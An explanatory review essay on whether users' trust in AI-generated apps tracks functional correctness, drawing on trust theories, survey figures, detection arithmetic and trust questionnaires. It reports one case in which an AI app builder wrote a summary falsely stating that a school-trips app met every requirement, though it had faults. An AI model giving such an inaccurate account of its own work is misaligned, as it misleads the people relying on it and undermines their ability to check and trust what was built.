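# How users come to trust AI-generated applications, and whether that trust tracks functional correctness

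## AI-generated applications, trust and functional correctness

An AI-generated application is a working program, usually a web app, whose code an AI wrote mostly or wholly from a description in ordinary language. Many of the people who request these programs, and most of the people who use them, cannot read the code. They have to judge an app by how it looks, what happens when they press the buttons, and the AI's description of it. Whether those judgements favour the apps that work is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because "works" and "trust" can each mean several things.

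### From request to running app

Suppose a woman wants an app that reminds her father to take each of his heart tablets and messages her when he misses one. She types this request into a prompt-to-app system, a product that turns one written request into a complete app she can run. *From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025), which compares three such systems (Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio), describes the system's job as making three parts work together. The front end is what appears in the browser, such as the list of tablets and the "taken" button. The back end is code on a server that works out when a reminder is due and whether the father has answered it. The database stores the tablets, the times and the record of doses.

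The AI model writes the code for all three. The system then starts the program and shows a preview, usually next to a chat window. If the program crashes at startup, the system can send the error message back to the model to try again. The woman tries the preview, asks for changes in the same plain language, and presses a button to publish the app. It now has a web address that her father can open on his phone.

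The user has seen screens and messages, but not the timer on the server, the way the database records a dose, the rules about who may read that record, or the code that runs when a reminder goes unanswered. Some systems will show these parts to anyone who asks, but database code is not much use to someone who can't read it.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no programming background used AI to create an app for managing school trips. She wrote most of the long specification in Romanian, and her co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, and publishing it took another three. At first glance the app looked impressive, and its sample data even included real Romanian schools. The AI also wrote a summary stating that the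 app met all the specified requirements.

The specification called for a list of pupils who had failed to pay for a trip at least a day in advance, but the list on the screen contained every pupil enrolled on a trip, including those who had paid. A careful reader could have caught this, because a column next to each name gave the payment status, with full debts in red, and the printable report on the same subject contained only the debtors. Mancas and Mancas judged the database query that the app displayed for this list to be correct, so checking that query would not have exposed the error. Another panel, meant to show what the database contained, left out two of the nine tables.

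Finding these faults took the pair more than 24 working hours, about 200 times as long as the AI took to build the app. The teacher tested how the app behaved, and the computer scientist tested the database and its queries. Most makers don't have a computer scientist to do that second part. Because this is one app from one system, it cannot show how common such faults are.

### Vibe coding, and how many people do it

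The popular name for this way of working is vibe coding, a term the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy introduced in a post on Twitter/X on 2 February 2025 (quoted in Sarkar and Drosos, 2025, *Vibe coding*). He described a kind of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists", accept every change the AI proposes, and paste error messages back to it without comment.

The term has since broadened considerably. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and needed two definitions. Under the minimum definition, a person states what they want mainly in natural language, and a language model writes the code and revises it over further turns. The stricter definition, which is closer to Karpathy's post, adds that the person reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts or rejects the result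 mainly by how it behaves. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, also describe vibe coders as evaluating the output primarily by running it.

Professional programmers can choose whether to vibe code in the strict form, without reading or editing the code. Sarkar and Drosos analysed about eight and a half hours of video of people vibe coding, all of whom had programming expertise, and found that they still scanned the code and sometimes edited it by hand. People without that expertise have only the strict form available, so findings about trust among vibe coders who can program do not automatically apply to them.

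It is hard to say how many AI-generated applications there are, because the largest figures come from companies that sell the tools. One of these is Lovable, a Swedish prompt-to-app company. *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026), written by the person responsible for growth there, reports that in November 2026 users started 1.2 million projects a week and apps built on the platform received more than a billion visits a month. *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (Lovable, 2026) puts the total in August at more than 60 million projects since the launch in November 2024. These figures count every project that somebody started, so the number of finished apps must be smaller, perhaps far smaller.

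Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reported that 80% of builders identified their roles as non-technical. *Lovable* (Stan, 2026), a news report on those figures, notes that they are unaudited. People in non-technical roles may also still be able to read code, particularly as founders and designers are among the platform's fastest-growing groups. Other tools attract a different mix of users. Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps, commissioned a survey of US workers who had built a tool for their job with AI coding tools such as Cursor or Claude Code. According to the account carried by the news site KRDO, about a third of the 818 respondents in May 2026 came from non-technical backgrounds.

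Adoption appears lower in surveys of the general public. All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics* surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2026 and found that 57% had heard of vibe coding, 13% had tried it, and 9% had used AI to build apps, tools or workflows. Base44, which sells an app builder, sponsored the survey. The respondents came from the online panel Prolific and were unusually heavy users of AI, with 83% using it at least weekly. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March, only half had used any AI service in the past week.

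If people who rarely use AI never vibe code, scaling the 13% down to match Ipsos gives about 8% of adults. This estimate is crude and already more than half a year old, but its order of magnitude seems plausible. Ipsos also found that 37% of people who had used AI in the past week had at some time used it for technical work such as maths, data analysis or programming. That is a little under a fifth of all adults, and app builders can only be some of them.

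### Makers and recipients

The woman who typed the request is the app's maker. Her father, who uses an app that another person had an AI build, is a recipient. Recipients probably far outnumber makers, given that Lovable apps get a billion visits a month, though one person can visit many times and some visitors are makers looking at their own work. In the Zapier survey, only 44% of builders were making tools purely for internal use. Even internal tools have recipients, because the maker's colleagues use them.

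Makers have several advantages in checking an app. They know what they asked for, and they can read the AI's account of what it did, try their own inputs, see error messages during building, and demand changes. They can usually also get at the code and stored data and show them to someone who understands them. But they tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the request, which the AI has probably handled.

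A recipient sees little more than the finished screens. The father may not know what his daughter asked for, or that an AI wrote the program. He can press buttons and see whether the result makes sense. But he knows things that she may not, such as which tablets he actually takes and whether the phone buzzed last night. In the school-trips case, a colleague who remembered which parents had paid might have spotted the error in the list of debtors sooner than anyone reading the database code.

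Nearly everyone can check whether an app appears on the screen. Ortiz and colleagues gave apps from their three systems to raters who had not built them, and also ran an automated check of whether each of the 288 apps had loaded. The raters' reports and the automated check agreed for 88% of the apps. This is only slightly reassuring, because an app can load perfectly and still send a reminder at the wrong hour.

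### What it means for an app to be correct

Functional correctness is the degree to which an app does what its maker asked, on every path through it and with every input that matters. The reminder app may work on its first day, when one tablet is due at eight in the morning. To be correct, it must also handle a dose due at half past midnight, two tablets due at the same minute, the night the clocks change, and the daughter deleting a tablet that the doctor has stopped. A fault in any of these cases can be a silent failure, in which the app keeps running and looks normal but does the wrong thing.

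Requests in ordinary language have gaps, so it is not always clear what an app's maker asked for. "Every eight hours" could mean eight hours after the last scheduled dose or eight hours after the father last pressed "taken", and with some medicines the difference could be dangerous. Where the request leaves a point open, a fair test of correctness has to allow either reading or use the one any sensible person would have expected. An app that reminds the father about tablets its maker has deleted is wrong, even though nobody would think to rule that out in the request.

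Usability and visual quality are separate from functional correctness. Usability is how easily the father can find his way around, read the text and confirm a dose. Visual quality covers whether the screens are attractive and whether the design suits its purpose. An attractive reminder app that is easy to use can still skip the midnight dose. For reasons like this, Ortiz and colleagues asked their raters separate questions about ease of use, visual appeal, visual appropriateness and trust. They state at the outset, as a premise rather than a finding, that visual polish, functional correctness and user trust often don't match.

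Ordinary use hardly ever tests an app's security. An app that lets strangers read the father's medical details does not do what his daughter wanted, even if she never thought to write that requirement down. When the father logs in and sees his own tablets, he learns that the app lets him in, but even a year of daily use would give him no evidence that it keeps others out. To check that, someone has to do what normal users don't, such as log in with a second account and try to open the first account's records. A missed reminder, by contrast, tends to come to light eventually, if he remembers that a tablet was due.

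Judging an app by its behaviour, the defining habit of strict vibe coding, therefore tests some requirements better than others. Siddeeq and colleagues list incorrect, incomplete and insecure output among the problems people can miss when they accept code based on how it behaves. Incomplete output, such as a missing button, is the easiest of these for a user to notice, and insecure output is the hardest.

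### Rating an app, trusting it and relying on it

Suppose a researcher asks the father how dependable the app is, and he rates it nine out of ten. His rating measures perceived trustworthiness, which is his judgement of how much the app deserves to be relied on, and he risks nothing by giving it.

Trust is a willingness to depend on an app when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. A man trusts the AI-generated medication reminder his daughter made if he is prepared to take down the paper chart on the fridge, knowing that a missed tablet could harm him and that the reminder might not come. Reliance is acting on that willingness. He relies on the app when he takes his tablets after the phone buzzes, without checking, and his daughter relies on it when she publishes it without further testing.

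Trust, reliance and use often go together, but one can occur without another. The father may give the app nine out of ten and still keep the chart on the fridge, because he doesn't want to risk his health on his opinion of an app. Or he may rely on the app without trusting it much, because his daughter lives far away and he has no other reminder. A stranger who spends ten minutes clicking through the app and entering invented tablets has used it without depending on it.

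These distinctions affect what a given piece of evidence can prove. Ortiz and colleagues had raters compare two apps side by side and record on a five-point scale which they trusted more. The raters faced no consequences from their choice, so their answers come closer to measuring perceived trustworthiness than trust. Lovable's visit counts record use on a very large scale, but they don't measure what the visitors believed or how much they had to lose.

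To test whether trust tracks functional correctness, a study has to compare how much people trust correct and faulty apps. Someone other than the users has to check each app against the request to establish how correct it is, and the users have to express their trust, or act on it, without knowing the results.

Two versions of the reminder app might have identical screens, but one drops any dose due after midnight. If a hundred people try each version, and 80 would give up the paper chart for the correct version and 79 for the faulty one, trust is high but almost unrelated to correctness. If the numbers are 40 and 10, people trust both versions less, but they trust the correct one much more than the faulty one. Researchers call this difference in trust between good and bad apps discrimination, and distinguish it from calibration, which concerns whether the overall level of trust is right.

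When an experiment compares apps that look identical and differ only in a fault, any difference in trust must come from the fault. Real apps differ in many ways at once. If the better-built ones also look better, people could trust the correct apps more without detecting any faults, which would still be useful to them as long as appearance and function went together. A study of matched apps and a study of real ones could therefore reach different answers without either being wrong, because the first measures whether users can find faults and the second measures whether they end up with apps that work.

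## Theories of how users come to trust software

Researchers who study trust in software mostly use two models, one of trust between people at work and one of trust in automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. Both predate prompt-to-app systems by about two decades or more, and parts of each fit poorly when an AI writes the program.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) treats trust as a willingness to depend on something despite a real chance of being let down. In its model, how much one person trusts another depends on judgements of the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the other person wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit to themselves. Integrity is whether they keep to principles the truster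 finds acceptable, including whether their actions match their words. The truster's propensity to trust also matters, especially before they know anything about the other person.

People act on trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive. A father might trust his daughter's reminder app enough to use it for his vitamins but still keep the paper chart for his heart tablets, where a mistake would be riskier. The outcome then changes his judgement of ability, benevolence and integrity, which changes his trust the next time.

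The concept of ability applies fairly easily to an AI author, but users can misjudge how far that ability extends. Mayer and colleagues stress that competence in one domain need not extend to another, and give the example of a technical expert whom nobody would send to meet an important customer. The father can tell from a clear list of tablets that the AI can lay out lists, but not whether the timer on the server can handle a dose after midnight.

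Benevolence is harder to attribute, because code has no intentions. The father probably thinks of his daughter, who does wish him well, but she didn't write the code and can't read it. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case, a mentor who means well but lacks ability and may seriously damage a protégé's career. The company that runs the prompt-to-app system also helped produce the app, and it presumably cares more about how many apps people publish than about this one.

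The obvious test of integrity is whether the AI describes its work truthfully. In the school-trips case it didn't, because its summary falsely stated that the app met every requirement. The companies' statements matter too. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) points out that AI firms market their tools as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for failures. Under the 1995 model, this mismatch should lower users' trust if they notice it.

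Mayer and colleagues (1995) limited their definition of trust to trust in an identifiable party who seems to act by choice. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they say, but does not trust the weather. Whether an AI counts as such a party is disputed. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that some philosophers think it makes no sense to speak of trusting an AI, for instance because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible, while others adapt theories of trust to fit AI. Most of the papers reviewed in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) still build on the 1995 model, though one warned that crediting technology with benevolence risks treating it as a person. Without settling this dispute, researchers can still study whether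 users end up depending on apps that work, because dependence shows in what users do.

### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. A person's beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which in turn shapes their intention to rely on it. Trust is based on the automation's performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation), and purpose (why its designers built it).

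The father can observe performance, at least on the doses he remembers, but a record of good performance applies only to the version of the code that produced it. If his daughter asks for larger buttons, the AI may also rewrite unrelated code, and she would have no easy way of knowing. Three months of punctual reminders would then be evidence only about the earlier version.

People who can't read code mostly can't examine process. The daughter can ask the AI to explain in plain language how the app schedules a dose. But the same AI wrote the code, and even a clear, sensible explanation is weak evidence that the program works as described.

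Lee and See address the problem of benevolence by noting that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. The maker of an AI-generated app describes its purpose in a few sentences, and the AI decides nearly everything else. The maker therefore knows the purpose better than anyone, which could mislead her. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose began with high trust in it, based on that purpose. A maker has written that description herself, so she would probably start with more trust in the app than a stranger would. An experiment could test this by giving the same app to both.

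People can also trust one part of a system more than another. In the factory simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but separate controllers. Those operators could see which controller had failed. An app's user reaches its timer, database and access rules through the same screens, and so has much less evidence about which part to doubt.

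### First impressions

Someone opening an unfamiliar app has no record of its performance. Lee and See argue that people also base trust on the familiar category they assign a thing to and on how it makes them feel, and that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. A reminder app that looks like one from a large pharmacy chain can gain trust in both ways before the user has pressed anything.

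The best-known evidence on first impressions comes from a study of websites. Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site’s Credibility?*, had 2,684 people each compare two live sites on the same subject and comment on their credibility. The look of the design came up in 46.1% of the comments. Only 8.6% mentioned how well the site functioned, and 3.6% mentioned a test the person had tried, such as running a search. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy, though people in an earlier national poll had called such things vital.

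These figures probably overstate how much looks matter for apps. Participants joined to earn a donation for a charity, so they had little reason to look closely, and the study counted what they mentioned, which may differ from what swayed them. Many of the sites were for reading and gave users little to operate. Search engines were the closest thing in the study to apps, and functionality came up in 20.5% of comments about them and users' own tests in 13.8%. An entertainment site that often failed to load ranked last of the ten in its category. In a parallel study, 15 experts in health and finance cared much less about appearance than ordinary users did and more about the quality of the information. People seem to rely on looks most when they have little else to judge by.

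*Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (Fogg, 2003) derives a simple rule from this and related work. A feature's effect on credibility is its prominence, meaning how likely people are to notice it, multiplied by how they interpret it. A user who notices a broken link may take it as a sign of neglect. A feature that nobody notices has no effect, however bad it is, and ordinary users are very unlikely to notice a silent failure.

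A screen's attractiveness also affects how people judge its other qualities. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* describes a 1995 study in which Kurosu and Kashimura had 26 people arrange the same elements into a screen for a cash machine, and then had 252 people rate the layouts. The more beautiful layouts also looked easier to use, with a correlation of 0.59. All but one of the features that professionals believed would make a screen easy to use had almost no relation to how easy it looked. In *Aesthetics and apparent usability*, Tractinsky (1997) ran three experiments in Israel to test whether the result would hold in another culture, and found very high correlations there.

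All of these people judged how easy a system would be to use before using it, and judgments made after use can differ. Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is Beautiful Really Usable?*, had 80 people shop in one of four versions of an online store, which differed in how attractive and how usable they were. Attractiveness did not affect how usable people found the store, but people who had struggled with a hard-to-use version rated it as less attractive afterwards. The difference in usability was large, so a milder problem might not have had this effect. Shoppers also know when they can't find the right page, whereas a patient may not notice that an app has dropped a dose from its schedule.

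### What a run of good experiences shows

If an app shows a visible fault, such as an error message, in 5% of uses, independently each time, the chance of 20 uses in a row without one is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. More than a third of users would therefore see no fault in their first 20 uses.

A user with such a record can calculate how high the app's visible failure rate, p, could still be. The chance of 20 clean uses is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. So 20 clean uses show, with 95% confidence, only that the visible failure rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean uses in a row, or about 100 days for a man who takes three tablets a day.

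Even this assumes that past uses resemble future ones. A hundred days of morning, noon and evening tablets leave the midnight dose untested.

Apparently trouble-free use is much weaker evidence of reliability when users can miss failures. Let f be the rate at which the app fails and d the chance that the user notices a failure. The user then notices a failure in a fraction fd of uses, and the chance of noticing none in n uses is (1 − fd)ⁿ. If the app fails 5% of the time and the user notices one failure in five, 82% of users will see nothing wrong in 20 uses. The 14% limit now applies to fd, so the true failure rate could be as high as 70%. If d is zero, seeing no failures puts no limit on the true failure rate, however long the user has used the app.

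Suppose a user thinks an app is equally likely to be sound or to have a fault that makes 5% of uses fail, and then notices no problem in 20 uses. If they would have noticed every failure, they should raise the probability that the app is sound from 50% to 74%. If they would have noticed one failure in five, they should raise it to only 55%, and if they would have noticed none, they should leave it at 50%. The 20 uses feel the same to the user in all three cases.

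The problem gets worse as trust grows, because d depends on attention. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people who only had to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many more when the automation was usually reliable. Operators may also monitor a system less once they trust it highly, so their trust can keep rising despite occasional faults. In the 1995 model, good outcomes improve the truster's opinion of the other party, and a father who doesn't realise that a reminder failed to arrive will count that day as a good outcome.

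He can break this loop by keeping the paper chart for a month and ticking off each dose when it is due, whether or not the phone has buzzed. He can then spot any missed reminder by checking the chart, which raises d close to one for missed reminders but doesn't show whether strangers can read his records.

Lee and See report that a small, unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large but constant one, which operators can learn to work around. Trust also holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines than when it starts low and improves. A maker who tries the obvious cases first is likely to see the app succeed before she finds its faults, and her trust may then survive those faults better than it should.

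### Why polish loses its value as a sign of quality

Fogg and colleagues remarked in 2002 that good visual design takes talent and hard work. This gave users some reason to treat it as a sign of reliable software, because an organisation that could pay a skilled designer could probably also pay someone to test the software. AI can now produce a polished design on request, so someone without a testing department can have an app that looks as professional as a pharmacy chain's.

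A hypothetical example shows how this weakens polish as a cue. Suppose that half of all apps work, and that 80% of the working ones look polished but only 20% of the faulty ones do. A polished app then has an 80% chance of working. If AI raises these shares to 95% and 90%, that chance drops to 51%, barely above the 50% for all apps. A cue's value depends on how much more often it accompanies a working app than a faulty one, so the difficulty of producing polish helped only because it made polish much less common among faulty apps.

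With the same numbers, an unattractive app is still mildly suspect, since only a third of such apps work. But users will seldom see one, because fewer than one app in twelve now looks unattractive.

Other cues have become easy to produce in the same way. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on signs of a real organisation behind it, such as a street address and photographs. An AI can produce both for a company that doesn't exist. An application can also display "Dose saved" with one line of code, whether or not the database has stored anything.

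This argument could fail if polish and function are still linked for some other reason. A more capable AI model may write both better screens and better back ends, and a maker who spends fifty requests perfecting the design may also have spent time on testing. Audits of real generated apps would be needed to measure how closely the two are related. Even if polish is now a much weaker sign of function, users may be slow to stop relying on it, because it often served them well in years of using professionally built software. The cues most likely to remain useful are those that a faulty app can't obtain as easily as a sound one, such as passing tests that someone else wrote.

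### Rival predictions

These theories suggest three simple accounts, in which users' trust depends on an app's appearance, on their own experience of success with it, or on its functional correctness. The accounts lead to different predictions when people compare two apps that differ in only one respect.

| If trust follows | Both apps work, but one looks better | The apps look alike, but one has a fault that users run into | The apps look alike, but one has a silent fault |
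|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | People trust the better-looking app more | No difference | No difference |
| Experienced success | No difference | People trust the app without the fault more | No difference |
| Correctness | No difference | People trust the app without the fault more | People trust the app without the fault more |

Only silent faults can show whether trust follows correctness or experienced success, because both accounts predict the same loss of trust when users run into a fault. For trust to follow correctness when a fault is silent, users have to learn about the fault in some way other than ordinary use. They might inspect the stored data, compare the app with an outside record, or hear from somebody who has. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, so one person who discovers that strangers can open the father's records could warn many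 other recipients.

People probably rely on both appearance and experience, and the theories predict when each should matter more. Appearance should matter most to a new user who tries an app for ten minutes with nothing at stake, while experience should matter more to someone who has used it for three months. Higher stakes should make people notice more. Fogg cites a 1999 experiment in which spelling mistakes damaged a web page's credibility more when readers needed the information more urgently. If that holds for apps, visible faults will reduce trust more when the stakes are higher, but higher stakes will help users find silent faults only if they prompt users to check things they otherwise wouldn't.

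A test of these predictions also needs enough faulty apps. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that people who accept everything a highly accurate AI suggests can perform well without being able to tell good advice from bad. Likewise, if 95 of every 100 apps worked, users who trusted all of them would be right 95% of the time, even if they could not recognise a faulty one.

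## Measuring trust and testing whether it tracks correctness

To test whether trust tracks correctness, researchers first need to measure how much users trust each app. They can use questionnaires or observe users' behaviour, though neither gives a complete measure of trust.

### Single questions and questionnaires

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask one question, such as "How much do you trust this app?", with answers from one to five. Answering takes seconds, so one person can rate many apps. But a rating of four may reflect the app's looks, its ease of use or the rater's opinion of AI in general, and researchers can't tell which from a single answer. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust in AI models that write code, argues for replacing single questions with measures that cover several aspects of trust.

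A questionnaire combines answers to several statements, so one misread statement matters less. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested two such questionnaires on 1,485 US adults. One was the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI), in which people rate from one to five how much they agree with eight statements, such as "The outputs of the AI are very predictable". Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

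The good chatbot scored 3.55 on average and the bad one 1.73, while the good car scored 3.14 and the bad one 1.65. People's answers to the eight statements were also highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

The TAI therefore registers a loss of trust when people see a system fail. But almost anyone could spot these failures, and the participants only watched videos, with nothing at stake. If a medication app silently skips the reminder for a midnight dose, a user who doesn't notice may still trust it highly, and even a perfect questionnaire will record that high trust.

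The other questionnaire, written in 2000 for automation in general, has 12 statements, and its designers treated distrust as the opposite of trust. Scharowski and colleagues found that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score, although people with more trust tended to have less distrust (a correlation of −0.67). For example, a father might trust an app to list his tablets and still suspect that it sells his data. The TAI produces only a trust score, so it would not show his distrust separately. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) offers a questionnaire for AI health advice that scores the two separately.

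These instruments concern trust, but *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PT-LLM-8, which is meant to measure perceived trustworthiness. People rate the large language model (LLM) they use most from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions. No one has validated the scale for apps, and a user would have trouble judging an app on several of the dimensions.

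| Dimension | What people rate in an LLM | What ordinary use of an app would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Gives accurate, reliable information | Errors, if the user already knows the right answer |
| Privacy | Keeps personal data secure | Almost nothing |
| Fairness | Gives unbiased responses | Little, without comparing many users |
| Safety | Avoids harmful content | Harm that appears on the screen |
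| Robustness | Performs well across topics and situations | Performance in the situations tried so far |
| Transparency | Explains how it produced its responses | Whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it is true |
| Accountability | Uses feedback to correct errors | Something to the maker, little to a recipient |
| Regulations and laws | Complies with them | Almost nothing |

Yankouskaya and colleagues tested the scale on 752 British adults who used an LLM almost daily or relied on one heavily. It was internally consistent (alpha = 0.90), and a single underlying factor accounted for about 64% of the variation in answers. The RMSEA, one measure of how well a single factor fits the data, was about 0.09, which is worse than the usual limits. Yankouskaya and colleagues attributed this to a known bias in small statistical models, and the other measures of fit were good.

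High consistency between questionnaire items is not evidence that the ratings are accurate. People who rated their LLM as more accurate also tended to rate it as more secure with their data. The correlation was 0.66, the second highest among the 28 pairs of items. Few users can have checked how their data is stored, so many were probably answering from a general impression, although firms that build accurate models may also protect data well. An attractive app could get higher trust ratings in the same way, because users like it overall.

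The validation compared people's scores with their personalities and their use of LLMs. Those who found their LLM more helpful, or felt more competent at using it, rated it as more trustworthy. The validation did not test whether the models people trusted gave better answers, and Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend comparing the ratings with technical evaluations in future work. The wording also blurs the distinction the scale is supposed to make, because every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will".

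In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026), five professionals used an adapted TAI to rate a tool that turns written descriptions into business process diagrams. The tool is closer to an app builder than a chatbot is, because its output can look finished and still be wrong. After two weeks of use, average trust was 48.8%, and none of the five reached 60%, the level suggested as acceptable. Usability was 67.2 out of 100, close to the benchmark of 68 for chatbots.

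The professionals filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after use, and rated the tool as a whole. They also judged the quality of the diagrams themselves. The results therefore can't show whether they trusted correct diagrams more than faulty ones, or how their trust changed. They warned that people without their training would need better output, because such people cannot readily detect errors.

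The 48.8% figure is hard to interpret. On the same conversion, the chatbot that got everything right in the video experiment scored only 64%. These percentages are positions on a scale of agreement, so a user whose answers convert to 64% isn't predicting that the system will work 64% of the time. To compare trust with correctness in the same units, researchers have to ask users for a prediction, with a question such as "Out of the next 100 doses, for how many will this app send a reminder on time?"

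### What people do

Researchers can also count acts of reliance, such as publishing an app without testing it, and compare them with the app's performance. All 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed made a similar comparison for advice from AI. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance.

In 20 of the 22, people worked in steps, typically answering a question themselves, then seeing the AI's advice and answering again. This shows whether the advice changed their minds or just matched their first answer. The procedure doesn't transfer easily to apps, because someone who can't program has no reminder app of their own to compare with the AI's. They can still predict what a correct app would do, such as make the phone buzz once at half past midnight on Tuesday. A researcher could record that prediction before the person tries the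 app, then see whether the person notices when the app fails.

Behaviour that looks like trust can have other causes, though. A maker who doesn't trust an app may still publish it untested because she is in a hurry or doesn't know how to test it.

Baltes and colleagues point out that questionnaires cannot capture situations in which people have actually made themselves vulnerable, and that the usual behavioural measures don't fully capture them either. Their example of real trust is parents leaving their children with a babysitter. For the reminder app, it would be the father giving up his paper chart. No ethical experiment could let him miss a dose, so researchers have to use a smaller loss instead, usually money. But a person who would bet two pounds on an app might not trust it with their health.

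### Whether accepting code means trusting it

Companies that sell coding assistants can record every suggestion a programmer accepts, so acceptance is easy to measure. Khati and colleagues describe a programmer accepting or rejecting a snippet of AI-written code as a typical trust relation. Baltes and colleagues object to equating acceptance with trust, and note that some articles that do so have authors at companies with a commercial interest in getting people to adopt the tools.

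A critical review covered 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024. Only 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of those defined trust, and one drew on an established model of it.

The main objection to measuring trust by acceptance is that trust is an attitude, while acceptance is an act that also depends on time pressure, the task and the likely consequences. Many programmers say they distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. Some may be relying on colleagues and automated tests to catch the errors instead, which Baltes and colleagues call "trust laundering". Programmers can also accept risky code without feeling much risk, because any harm may come later and affect someone else. People who make apps for others are in a similar position, but they usually don't have colleagues or tests to catch the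 errors.

Even if acceptance measured trust perfectly, a high acceptance rate would not show that the trust was deserved. A company could raise the rate by improving the generated code or by making the "accept" button larger.

There is still a good case for using acceptance to measure trust in experiments. Baltes and colleagues cite an argument that behavioural measures may work well as proxies for trust when researchers compare treatments. If researchers randomly assign people a correct or a faulty app, both groups should contain about as many hurried, careless or trusting people. A difference in acceptance between large groups then probably comes from the fault, even though researchers can't tell why any one person accepted.

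Accepting a change is a useful measure of trust only if refusing is a real option. A strict vibe coder routinely accepts every change, so the acceptance rate will be close to 100% for both good and bad code. The decision to publish the app, or to depend on it for something that matters, should be more informative.

Reliance is also worth studying in its own right, because a faulty app does harm when people depend on it, whether or not they trust it. The objection by Baltes and colleagues seems right about terminology, and it matters most when a company presents a rising acceptance rate as evidence of rising trust. Acceptance is still a reasonable measure of whether people end up depending on apps that work, as long as the researcher calls it reliance and checks whether the apps work.

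### Calibration and discrimination

Once each app has a test result and each user has decided which apps to trust, the simplest measure of calibration is

calibration gap = share of apps trusted − share of apps that work.

A positive gap means users trust the apps too much overall, and a negative gap means they trust them too little. If users give predictions instead of yes-or-no decisions, their average prediction replaces the share of apps trusted.

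Discrimination requires two further proportions:

hit rate = correct apps trusted ÷ all correct apps

false-trust rate = faulty apps trusted ÷ all faulty apps.

The standard way to combine them comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-trust rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The theory assumes that every app gives the user an impression of soundness, and that the user trusts the app if that impression is strong enough. Correct and faulty apps produce two overlapping bell curves of impressions, and d' is the distance between their centres. If d' is zero, the user can't tell correct apps from faulty ones.

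In the following invented example, three users each judge the same 100 apps, of which 60 are correct and 40 are faulty.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct apps trusted (of 60) | 54 | 42 | 36 |
| Faulty apps trusted (of 40) | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| False-trust rate | 75% | 10% | 60% |
| d' | 0.61 | 1.81 | 0 |
| Calibration gap (percentage points) | +24 | −14 | 0 |
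| Share of trusted apps that work | 64% | 91% | 60% |

User C has a calibration gap of zero but no discrimination. C trusts 60 apps and 60 apps work, but they aren't the same 60. Picking 60 at random would give the same result on average. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers distinguish trust that matches what a system can do from trust that rests on good evidence, and C has only the first kind.

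User B trusts too few apps, rejecting 18 that work, but is by far the best at telling correct apps from faulty ones. The same theory predicts that if each user were shown one correct app and one faulty app and asked to pick the correct one, B would be right about 90% of the time, A would be right about 67% of the time, and C would do no better than chance.

B is also more cautious than A, but caution alone would not close the gap. If A became strict enough to trust only 10% of the faulty apps, with no improvement in d', A's hit rate would fall to 25%, and A would trust 15 correct apps and 4 faulty ones. The share of trusted apps that work would rise from 64% to 79%, but A would reject 45 working apps. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could similarly make people safer without making them better at finding faults.

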